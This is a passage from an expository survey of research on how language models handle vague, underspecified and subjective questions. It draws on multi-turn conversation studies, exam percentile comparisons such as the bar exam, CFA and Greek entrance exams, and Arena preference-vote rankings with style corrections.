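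Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The 90th-percentile score fell by only 16 percent, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could still do most of the tasks, but their success varied much more between runs.

By the end of these conversations the model had every detail it needed, so missing information can't directly explain a wrong final answer. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too much on their own first attempts. When a final message repeated all the details, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below its 93.0 with the full instruction.

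Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this explanation by replacing all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and having it write the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong result, 51 percent of 595 failures became successes, but 15 percent of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these reversals would happen in any rerun. The average score over all tasks rose by 2.7 points, so a model's earlier replies account for a small part of the overall loss, although they matter a good deal in some conversations.

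### Newer models

Models still lose accuracy when a task is stated gradually, but less than in 2025. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports on a rerun by Laban's team, in which the drop shrank from 39 to 33 percent. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. In September 2026, Li and colleagues published their own rerun of the six tasks, counting only the final answer. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. The loss was large for tool calls and database queries and smallest for summaries. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions but did not have the smallest loss, so doing well on fully stated tasks does not guarantee doing well when they are stated gradually.

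Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, separated information that users give late from other things that happen in conversations, such as users changing their minds. The figures below show the percentage of tasks GPT 5.5 got right. In the right-hand column, the user held back some details and revealed them in two later messages.

| Task | Number of tasks | All details at once | Some details later |
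|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 200 | 99 | 96 |
| Database queries | 100 | 80 | 76 |
| Search | 100 | 65 | 46 |
| Fixing software | 50 | 86 | 80 |

With so few tasks, chance could account for much of the difference in every row except search. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o's score fell from 93.8 to 67.9 on problems from the same mathematics collection. Newer models therefore seem much better at using details that arrive late in simple arithmetic problems, although Tack and colleagues spread the details over fewer messages. Search may be harder because a model that starts too early fills the conversation with irrelevant results, which Tack and colleagues suggest distract it. When the user also revised details and switched tasks, GPT 5.5's mathematics score fell to 80.5, but that drop comes mainly from the task switches and has little to do with vagueness.

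Training can also remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training models to wait until the user has supplied everything before answering. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, from 44.7 to 71.7 percent on instructions given piece by piece. This result fits *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), which attributes the loss to a gap between what users express and what models understand rather than to a lack of ability.

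### Requirements that nobody states

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts whose missing details were never supplied. The three tasks were explaining code, advising travellers and describing products, each with 20 requirements. A travel adviser, for example, should warn about the weather and remind people about visas. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements and left out the other ten, and the selection varied so that every requirement was stated in some prompts and omitted in others. Programs and model judges then checked whether the answers from GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 met all 20.

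Models met a requirement 22.6 percent less often, on average, when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1 percent of cases they met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. They did this more often for requirements about format (70.7 percent) than for those that apply only in certain situations (22.9 percent), such as a visa reminder, which matters only for trips abroad. When a developer moved to a newer version of a model, large drops in how often the model met a requirement were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

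Stating every requirement does not fully solve the problem, because models can miss more of them when a prompt contains many. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met about 98.7 percent of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0 percent and Llama 3.3 met 79.7 percent. Some requirements conflicted, but Yang and colleagues found that models also neglected many that didn't conflict. A longer, more exact request can therefore get a worse answer on some points than a short one that leaves obvious requirements unstated.

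A model could avoid bad guesses by noticing a gap in a request and asking about it. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaAmbig*, tested this with 660 research plans, each with one gap that would stop a programmer from building the intended method. One plan did not make clear what "activated parameters" covered, so two programmers could have built comparison networks of different sizes. In 163 plans, the gaps were real ones reported by people who had tried to follow published work. The researchers made the other 497 by altering one detail in a complete plan, so these plans directly test the effect of wording.

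Models are much better at asking about a gap they have been told about than at finding one. The best of the 13 models, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored only 9.6 percent at finding the real gaps and 12.2 percent at finding the artificial ones. When Ma and colleagues told it what the gap was, it asked for the right information in 80.6 percent of the real cases. Its score for finding gaps was low partly because it also had to classify each gap correctly. Without that requirement, its success rate over all the real cases rose from 16.0 to 40.5 percent. In a separate test, supplying the missing information raised the share of plans that were ready to build from 14 to 98 percent.

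### Permitted coarseness and missing information

These results mostly support the prediction that models do better when a coarser answer is allowed and worse when the question leaves out information. Suppose a model picks the meaning the asker intended with probability q, and then answers that question acceptably with probability p. Its chance of success is q × p. Allowing a coarser answer raises p, while leaving out a detail lowers q. If p is 0.4 for an exact date and 0.9 for a decade, and the question is clear (q = 1), asking for the decade raises the chance of success from 40 to 90 percent. If the question has two equally likely meanings (q = 0.5), the chances are 20 percent for the date and 45 percent for the decade.

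The prediction needs some qualifications. Allowing coarser answers helps only if the model gives them, and PaLM 2 usually didn't until its answers were combined or its instructions changed. Missing information does no harm if the model does what the asker wanted by default, as it did for many of the unstated format requirements. The evidence that missing information does harm is also much stronger than the evidence that allowing coarser answers helps, which comes mainly from one study of old models.

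Asking for a less precise answer can also make missing information irrelevant. A model asked for the day of the peace at Münster must work out which of two treaties the asker means, but both date from 1648, so it can give the year without knowing which one. This doesn't help with the Cardinals' stadium, because the only answer that covers both teams is something like "in the United States", which is useless.

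Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, looked at questions in which both kinds of vagueness occur. Fermi problems, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, ask for rough estimates, such as how far the ocean would rise if the ice caps melted. The marking is generous:

score = max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(estimate / reference answer)| / 3)

Liu and colleagues separated 252 clear, neutral and concise problems from 304 that lacked at least one of those qualities. The marking was generous, and an estimate ten times too high or too low still scored 0.67. Even so, GPT-4 did better on the clear problems, scoring 0.511 against 0.467 with a plain prompt and 0.568 against 0.499 with the most detailed prompt. This is weaker evidence than the rewording experiments because the two groups contained different problems, GPT-3.5 did the sorting, and all the models are now old.

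All these experiments compare models with themselves. They measure how often answers are wrong or incomplete, but they cannot show whether the same vagueness would affect human experts more or less. Nearly all their questions also have a definite correct answer. Subjective questions need a different test because they have no correct answer to hold fixed while the wording changes.

### How stable subjective answers are

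Researchers can reword a subjective question and see whether the model gives the same answer. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, did this with open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They compared three sets of multiple-choice questions that have correct answers, on school subjects and cultural knowledge, to three sets that ask for opinions or values, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. For each question they measured consistency, the share of versions to which the model gave its most common answer. If it gives that answer to eight of ten versions, consistency is 0.8.

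Average consistency was 0.849 for questions with correct answers and 0.787 for subjective ones. The gap depended heavily on what Kamal and colleagues changed.

| Change | Questions with correct answers | Subjective questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
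| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

The last four rows cover changes to the wording itself. Across those rows, consistency averages about 0.94 for questions with correct answers and 0.92 for subjective ones. Most of the overall gap therefore comes from how the answer options are presented, which isn't a factor when someone asks a chatbot a question and gets an open-ended answer. Kamal and colleagues did not test open-ended answers.

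Inconsistency means something different for the two kinds of question. If a precise question has one correct answer and rewording doesn't change its meaning, at most one of the model's differing answers can be right. Even if the most common answer is always right, a consistency of 0.849 means that 15.1 percent of the replies were wrong. The true error rate could be much higher, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer has perfect consistency.

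The 0.787 for subjective questions doesn't imply such a minimum, because a model that calls the Peace of Westphalia a good settlement in one version and a bad one in another may have given two defensible answers, as a person with mixed feelings might. But if reversing the options changes a model's position on a political question, a single reply is weak evidence of the position it would usually take.

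A model's answers can also vary when the wording stays the same. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, put 12 questions to Gemini 30 times each, reduced every reply to its main claim, and measured how much the claims differed in meaning, with 0 for no difference. The average was 0.105 for four questions with checkable answers, 0.192 for four philosophical ones, such as whether people have free will, and 0.343 for four about the model's own experience. With only four questions in each group, the difference between checkable and philosophical questions fell just short of statistical significance. The measure also counts differences that have nothing to do with error. Gemini answered a question about a piece of code correctly all 30 times, yet those replies scored 0.187, slightly higher than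 the 0.181 for its replies about free will.

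## Examinations that contain both closed questions and essays

The wording experiments compared models only with themselves. Examinations written for people also allow models to be compared with human candidates. Many have one part with closed questions, where the candidate picks an option or gives a short fixed answer, and another that requires essays or worked solutions. Thousands of people have taken both parts, and the same model can take both too.

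The human results matter because raw marks on the two parts aren't directly comparable. Suppose a model gets 80 percent on the closed questions and 70 percent on the essays, while a typical candidate gets 78 percent and 50 percent. The model is about average on closed questions and well above average on essays, even though its essay mark is lower. A percentile adjusts for this because it is the share of candidates the model outscored. An easy paper or a generous marking scheme raises everyone's marks but leaves the ranking roughly unchanged. The method works only if markers hold the model and the candidates to the same standard.

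### GPT-4's percentiles

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made this kind of comparison well known. It included the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admission test for postgraduate study.

| Part of the GRE | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 63rd percentile | 99th percentile |
| Quantitative | 25th percentile | 80th percentile |
| Writing | 54th percentile | 54th percentile |

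GPT-4 also scored only 2 out of 5 on Advanced Placement English Literature, an exam for American high school students, which put it between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. These results contradict the popular impression, since the model ranked lowest where the questions were most open. But GPT-4 got the top score in US History, which also includes essays, and came only between the 6th and 12th percentiles on the AMC 10, a multiple-choice mathematics contest.

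The GRE writing result was also a single mark, 4 out of 6. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024), professional GRE raters marked 200 essays from each of ten models without knowing that any came from AI. GPT-4 averaged 4.53, GPT-4o 4.67 and Gemini 4.78. The scoring program that the GRE uses alongside its raters gave every GPT-4o essay a 5 or 6, while the raters gave 39 percent of them a 4 or less. Zhong and colleagues explain this gap by the essays' almost faultless language and shallow content, since the program mostly measures language.

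OpenAI's best-known result was GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam for American lawyers, which it reported as about the 90th percentile. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) showed that this figure fits only a February sitting in Illinois, and recalculated the percentiles for other groups. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. Multiple-choice questions and written answers each make up half of the total score, and examiners scale both halves to about the same average. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half.

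| Compared with | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 95th percentile | 69th percentile |
| July candidates | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 ranked lower on the written half in every group, but the gap grows from 26 points in the first row to 54 in the last, although the model's answers are the same. The written percentile falls so far in the last row because Martínez set the passing standard for each half at 135, just below GPT-4's 140. About 31 percent of first-time candidates score below 135 and 42 percent below 140. Of the 69 percent who score at least 135, then, about 16 percent (11 in 69) scored lower than GPT-4.

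The written score is also less reliable than the multiple-choice score. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, but found that the markers of the written answers had not followed official practice. They were lawyers on the team that ran the test, with no reported training as bar examiners. They had no official rubric and compared GPT-4's answers with sample answers whose scores were unknown.

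### Finance examinations

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme qualifies investment professionals through three levels of examination. The first two are entirely multiple-choice, and Level III adds written answers in which candidates apply what they know to a described case.

In 2025, models no longer did obviously worse on written answers than on multiple choice. Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, gave 23 models a mock Level III exam with 60 multiple-choice and 43 written questions. A certified human grader and GPT-4.1 each marked all 989 written answers. The models averaged 68 percent on the written part by the human's marks, and 69 percent on multiple choice. The human gave 5.6 points more than GPT-4.1 on average, possibly because the researchers had told GPT-4.1 to be strict.

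For some models, whether there was a gap between multiple-choice and written scores depended on the marker. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.0 percent on the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 gave its written answers 75.2 percent, and the human marker gave them 83.2 percent.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, tested newer models on three mock Level III exams, with 132 questions of each kind. The model o4-mini marked the written answers. The first two columns of figures below are percentages from runs in which the models had to reason step by step. The last column adjusts the multiple-choice score for guessing. Each question had three options, so a model that knows the answers to a share k of them and guesses blindly at the rest should score k + (1 − k)/3. Solving for k gives

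k = (score − 1/3) / (2/3)

| Model | Written answers | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 92.0 | 80.3 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8 | 86.4 | 79.6 |
| Grok 4 | 80.2 | 78.0 | 67.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 79.0 | 74.2 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.0 | 81.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 75.0 | 62.5 |

On the unadjusted marks, three of the six models did better on written answers and the other three on multiple choice. After the adjustment, five did better on written answers and the sixth was about level. Neither comparison is accurate, because models don't guess blindly and written answers can earn partial credit. Human candidates gain from guessing too, so comparing percentiles would mostly remove this problem, but Patel and colleagues had no human scores for the two parts. They also warn that a model judge may favour longer answers. Gemini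 3.0 Pro's written score rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent when it had to reason step by step, while its multiple-choice score fell slightly.

### Law examinations

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models had the same time limits as human candidates. On the 50 closed questions, GPT-4.1 scored 74 percent and Bielik, a Polish model, scored 70 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet ran out of time after 30 questions, of which it got 20 right. Each model then had to write a judgment on a case, and the official examining committee gave none of them a passing mark. GPT-4o, used as a judge, often gave different marks from the committee.

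The closed scores were not strong by human standards, although the results resemble the 2023 pattern of respectable closed scores and poor writing. Each closed question offered only two or three options, and the models could search the relevant laws. The examiners thought a person with the same access would have got everything right. The models' legal work contained weak arguments, but also wrong citations, which anyone can check against the statute book. So a model can do poorly on an open task partly because it gets precise facts wrong.

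Law professors at the University of Maryland have repeatedly graded AI answers to their final exams on the same curve as their students' answers, which gives nearly the same information as a percentile. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 earned grades from A+ to B, while GPT-4-turbo had earned B+ to D three semesters earlier. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 earned A+ to B+ in spring 2026. The professors saw no clear improvement over o3, but they accept that the apparent plateau could be noise because there were so few exams.

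o3's lowest grade, in administrative law, again shows how much an open answer depends on facts. The professors attributed the grade to the Supreme Court overturning *Chevron*, a central precedent, after the model's training data ended.

Law finals are usually mostly essays, so these grades are good evidence that AI's written answers are now as good as those of strong students. The grades are much better than one would expect from GPT-4's percentiles on the written part of the bar exam, though the two exams differ. Because the grades are for whole exams, they can't show whether AI ranks higher on essays than on closed questions.

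### Greek school examinations

*Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, September 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison by subject. It tested four fairly small open models on questions collected from two sets of Greek entrance exams, one for selective state schools and one for universities. For closed questions, the models gave the letter or number of the option they chose, and a program checked it. For open questions, they wrote full answers, which another model, Gemma-3-27B, marked from 0 to 1 using instructions for each subject.

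The table gives percentage scores for the two larger models on the university exams.

| Subject | Gemma-4-26B, closed | Gemma-4-26B, open | Qwen3-32B, closed | Qwen3-32B, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.1 | 91.6 | 71.0 | 93.4 |
| Chemistry | 76.9 | 84.5 | 63.5 | 88.5 |
| Physics | 66.2 | 70.6 | 55.4 | 74.7 |
| Biology | 56.8 | 69.8 | 56.8 | 70.9 |
| History | 50.0 | 66.2 | 53.3 | 63.3 |
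| Economics | 78.6 | 76.8 | 59.5 | 74.6 |
| Computer science | 93.3 | 77.9 | 86.7 | 86.5 |
| Greek language | 86.7 | 82.0 | 86.7 | 79.9 |
| Ancient Greek | 68.9 | 65.5 | 75.6 | 64.6 |
| Latin | 66.7 | 64.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 |

Both models scored higher on open questions in mathematics, the natural sciences and history. Both scored higher on closed questions in the three language subjects and computer science, although Qwen's difference in computer science was negligible. In economics, one model scored higher on open questions and the other on closed ones. Over all ten subjects, Qwen scored 75.5 percent on open questions and 66.1 percent on closed ones, and Gemma scored 74.0 and 72.5 percent.

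Both models got their highest open scores in mathematics, where open questions are usually still precise because the full solution they ask for is either right or wrong. The advantage over closed questions in mathematics may come from the answer format. A model that writes out a solution can work through the problem and earn marks for correct steps, while one that must output a single letter gets full marks or none. Kyriazi and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models can explain their reasoning but have trouble turning it into the required option. When the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt, closed scores on the university exams rose by about 6 points for both larger models. Qwen's open score barely changed, and Gemma's fell by almost 4 points.

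A third group of questions required a word or short phrase, for instance to fill a gap in a text, with no options to choose from. All four models did worst on these. On the university exams, Gemma scored 28.7 percent and Qwen 23.9 percent. The low scores seem to support the popular impression, since the questions were precise and the models could gain little by guessing, but they may partly reflect wording and format because a program matched each answer to the key.

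The open scores have the opposite problem, because the marker sometimes gave wrong answers 0.25 for effort. If it had done so for every wrong answer and marked the rest correctly, Qwen's score of 75.5 percent would mean that about 67 percent of its answers were right, and the lead of its open score over its closed score would shrink from 9 points to 1. That is the extreme case, since Kyriazi and colleagues describe the leniency as occasional. The researchers also left essays, the most open part of the exams, out of the main benchmarks because no official answers exist for them.

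The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse pattern, scoring 49.5 percent on closed questions and 30.8 percent on open ones. Many of the closed questions had only a few options, sometimes just two, so the model could have earned much of its closed score by guessing. Memorized exam papers are less likely to explain the differences between formats, because the patterns were similar on questions the researchers had kept private.

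### Different content, full marks and missing human scores

Even within one subject, the closed and open questions test different things, and the topic can affect scores substantially even when the format stays the same. On the multiple-choice CFA papers, Patel and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Grok 4 made almost no mistakes in quantitative methods, while leading models got roughly 17 to 21 percent of the Level II ethics questions wrong. A model could therefore score lower on a written paper than on a closed one solely because the written paper contains more ethics and less calculation.

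Models now get full marks on some closed-question papers, which also makes the two formats harder to compare. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) reports a newspaper's test in which Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions on South Korea's university entrance exam. A better model could not score higher on those questions, but it could still write better essays. The gap in scores between formats can therefore shrink even if models are improving equally fast at both. Percentiles don't solve this problem, because a model already level with the best human candidates cannot rank higher.

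As of 2025, AI systems still had room to improve on closed questions in specialist fields. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams, reports that a doctoral-level jurist appeared to outperform the reasoning models of the time on 30 multiple-choice questions about Swiss law.

None of the CFA, Polish or Greek studies ranks models against human candidates separately on each format, as Martínez did for GPT-4. Adding human scores is difficult. The *LEXam* researchers had people answer some of the open questions, then decided that a direct comparison with models would be inappropriate. Law students write concisely because they have little time, a limit that models don't have. The researchers had also designed their model judge's instructions for AI answers, and its scores matched experts' opinions less well when a person had written the answer. Human markers could replace the judge,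 but they would still be comparing a student's short, rushed answer with a much longer one from a model.

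## Preference votes and blind comparisons with human answers

Most chatbot users simply decide whether they like an answer, rather than marking it against a standard as an examiner would. Researchers collect these preferences by asking people to choose between two models' answers, or between a model's answer and a person's without knowing which is which. Of all the evidence, these comparisons most favour the popular impression that AI systems answer vague and subjective questions better than precise ones.

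### How voting sites rank models

The best-known voting site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, became LMArena and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the procedure. A user types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had ranked 427 models based on 9.2 million votes.

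The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each model a strength β:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B)))

The site calculates the strengths that best fit all the votes, then scales them so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the model in second place, so it should win about 51 percent of votes between the two. It should win 55 percent against the model in fifteenth place, which was 34 points behind, and 78 percent against Granite 4.1 8B, a much smaller model with 1,305 points.

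Arena's *Ranking method* adds a range of plausible ranks for each model because small leads can result from chance in sampling. Rankings also depend on the formula used. Researchers got different results when they applied four ranking methods to the same votes, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025).

Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 100 points to every model would leave all the predicted votes the same. The ratings therefore can't be used to directly compare kinds of question. A model could rank first in creative writing even if every model wrote terrible poems. The top model has 1,549 points for software questions and 1,525 for creative writing, but models don't necessarily answer software questions better, since each category has its own scale.

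### Rankings by kind of question

The rankings can show whether the same models do well on different kinds of question. The table combines the overall ranking with Arena's rankings for creative writing (1.5 million votes) and for software and IT (3.1 million votes).

| Model | All questions | Creative writing | Software and IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st | 4th | 1st |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
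| Muse Wonder | 4th | 12th | 3rd |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th | 3rd | 9th |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8th | 1st | below 15th |

The order of the models changes between categories, but the gaps in score are modest. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Muse Wonder by 37 points in creative writing, so it should win about 55 percent of comparisons between the two. Some older models' ranks differ more between categories. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, ranks 71st for creative writing and 135th for software.

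Models that score about the same on general prompts can differ widely on demanding ones. In November 2025, the site introduced an expert ranking based on the 5.5 percent of prompts that show the most specificity and depth of reasoning, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares this ranking with the general one, using data from 1 December 2025. Grok 4.1 was 5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on general prompts but 105 points behind on expert ones. By the rating formula, Grok would win 51 percent of votes against Claude on general prompts and 35 percent on expert prompts.

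The two models may have answered everyday questions about equally well, or one may have been better in ways that voters didn't notice. Votes alone can't show which. The expert prompts also come from users who know more about the subject, so the voters changed as well as the questions.

### Correcting for length and formatting

Long, neatly formatted answers tend to win votes. To separate this effect from the quality of the content, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula in August 2024. With length alone, it becomes:

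P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γz)))

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

γ is the strength of voters' preference for length, which the computer estimates from the votes at the same time as the models' strengths. Dividing by the combined length makes the difference relative, so an answer of 40 words against one of 20 gives z = 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives 0.02. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. Statisticians call these added variables covariates.

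Suppose γ is 0.6, a made-up value, and two models are equally good, but one always writes answers twice as long. The longer answer then wins 55 percent of the votes. Without the correction, the wordier model would be rated about 35 points higher, roughly the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026.

The correction noticeably changed the 2024 ranking. The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first. Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect. Li and colleagues warn that the analysis is observational and that length and quality may be correlated. If an answer is long because it works through a problem step by step, the correction may remove credit the model earned.

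A later version also adjusts for emojis and tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to label each reply's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative replies beat them 54 percent of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. After the adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

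That version of Llama 4 also shows that a developer can tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, the site said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best score inflates a rating even without any tuning. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest rating would be about 10 points too high on average.

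People who vote for a longer or warmer answer may be rewarding something other than correctness. That doesn't prove they are mistaken, since a clear layout helps readers and some people want a cheerful reply. The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying the style correction to its search ranking by default after finding that style affected those votes differently.

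### Graders who know what the asker needs

Most questions on voting sites are open-ended. Malaviya and colleagues sorted a set of test questions, including 2,500 from Chatbot Arena, and found that about three quarters of the full set were open-ended. Graders agreed more often on such questions when they knew something about the person asking.

That experiment used 1,881 of the questions, which three language models agreed needed more context. For each one, the researchers had a model write up to ten follow-up questions with possible answers. A request for a five-day Swiss itinerary, for example, might prompt questions about budget, travelling companions and preferred activities. The researchers then picked one consistent set of answers, such as a mid-range budget and a family that likes hiking, and compared pairs of models in three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the graders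 were given these details. In the second, only the graders were given them, and in the third, the models were also given them before answering.

The rise in agreement is less certain for human graders than for model judges. All six increases among model judges were statistically significant, compared with one of six among human graders. The human graders judged 100 questions for each pair of models, so small increases were hard to detect.

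The preferred model could also change. These are the human graders' majority verdicts on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, in percent:

| Who saw the details | GPT-4o better | Gemini better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 49 | 11 |
| Graders only | 41 | 51 | 9 |
| Graders and models | 53 | 33 | 14 |

Giving the details only to the human graders made almost no difference, so the reversal in their preferences seems to come mainly from GPT-4o's better use of the details. The reversal is also smaller than it looks. The first row corresponds to 33 verdicts against 40, which could easily be chance, so the change is from a near tie to a fairly clear lead. Model judges, which graded all 1,881 questions, preferred Gemini by 53 to 39 percent without the details, GPT-4o by 54 to 46 when only the judges had them, and GPT-4o by 68 to 32 when the answering models had them too.

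Graders who knew the details also cited style, tone or length less often, and relevance and correctness more often, by about 5 to 7 percentage points. This suggests that vague questions encourage people to judge answers by surface qualities, though vagueness explains only a small part of how they judge.

The problem is less serious for Arena than for a test where graders mark other people's questions, because the person who votes on Arena usually wrote the question and knows their own budget. The models don't have that information, so they have to write for an imagined average user. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default answers suited different readers. The answers seemed to suit Western, better-off and younger or middle-aged people best, and people with a basic knowledge of the subject better than experts. Human ratings matched Gemini's moderately well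 for age and culture but only weakly for income. So a model can get a high average vote even if its answers serve some askers poorly.

### Blind comparisons with people

Voting sites compare models only with each other, but several experiments have asked people to judge AI answers against human ones without being told who wrote them. In *When ELIZA meets therapists* (2025), Hatch and colleagues had 13 therapists and ChatGPT reply to short descriptions of problems in couples therapy. The 830 participants who read the replies could rarely tell which were which, and generally rated ChatGPT's replies higher on the principles of good therapy. ChatGPT's wording was also more positive, which may explain part of its advantage and fits the finding about tone on Arena.

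*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people in total. Participants read about someone's good or bad experience and compared replies to it. They preferred the AI's replies and found them more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders. Participants still preferred the AI's replies when the researchers revealed who had written each one, so the preference did not depend on mistaking the AI for a person.

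*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared moral advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. American participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The difference was small, but a professional advice columnist is a much stronger comparison than an average member of the public.

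All these raters were lay people, but *CounselBench* (2025) had 100 mental health professionals assess replies from GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini and online human therapists to real patients' questions. The professionals often rated the models higher than the therapists for quality, but frequently flagged the models' replies for safety problems, such as medical advice that a counsellor has no authority to give. Therapists who answer strangers on a website may write less carefully than they would for their own clients.

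Experts and lay readers have disagreed more clearly about creative writing. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) compared poems by ChatGPT with poems by well-known poets. Non-expert readers rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery think the AI poems were easier to understand because they were simpler, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence.

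In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had three leading models and writers with graduate training imitate the styles of 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers chose between passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality (1 means no preference, and lower numbers favour the human). Lay readers' preferences were mixed.

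The experts began to prefer the AI's writing after the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. The odds ratio rose to 1.87 for quality, a modest preference for the AI, and to 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. So the experts had disliked how those models wrote by default, which further training could change. However, the task was to imitate an established style in a short passage, which is different from inventing a style or sustaining a novel.

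Together, these experiments are good evidence that people often like AI's answers to subjective questions at least as much as those of capable humans. They don't show that AI does better on subjective questions than on precise ones, because none of them also gave the same people and models precise questions. A model that is slightly better than an advice columnist at giving advice might be far better than the same columnist at arithmetic, so a study would need to compare the model's lead over humans on both kinds of question.

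### Do people reward answers that take no side?

AI answers may be popular because they avoid taking sides and readers mistake this for wisdom. The idea is plausible because Forer's students rated a personality sketch that fitted everyone as a good description of themselves.

Models can be non-committal on subjective questions. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, each with two possible positions. The questions included moral dilemmas, unsolved scientific questions and matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. For sets with enough human answers, the researchers generally kept questions on which at most 70 percent of people agreed.

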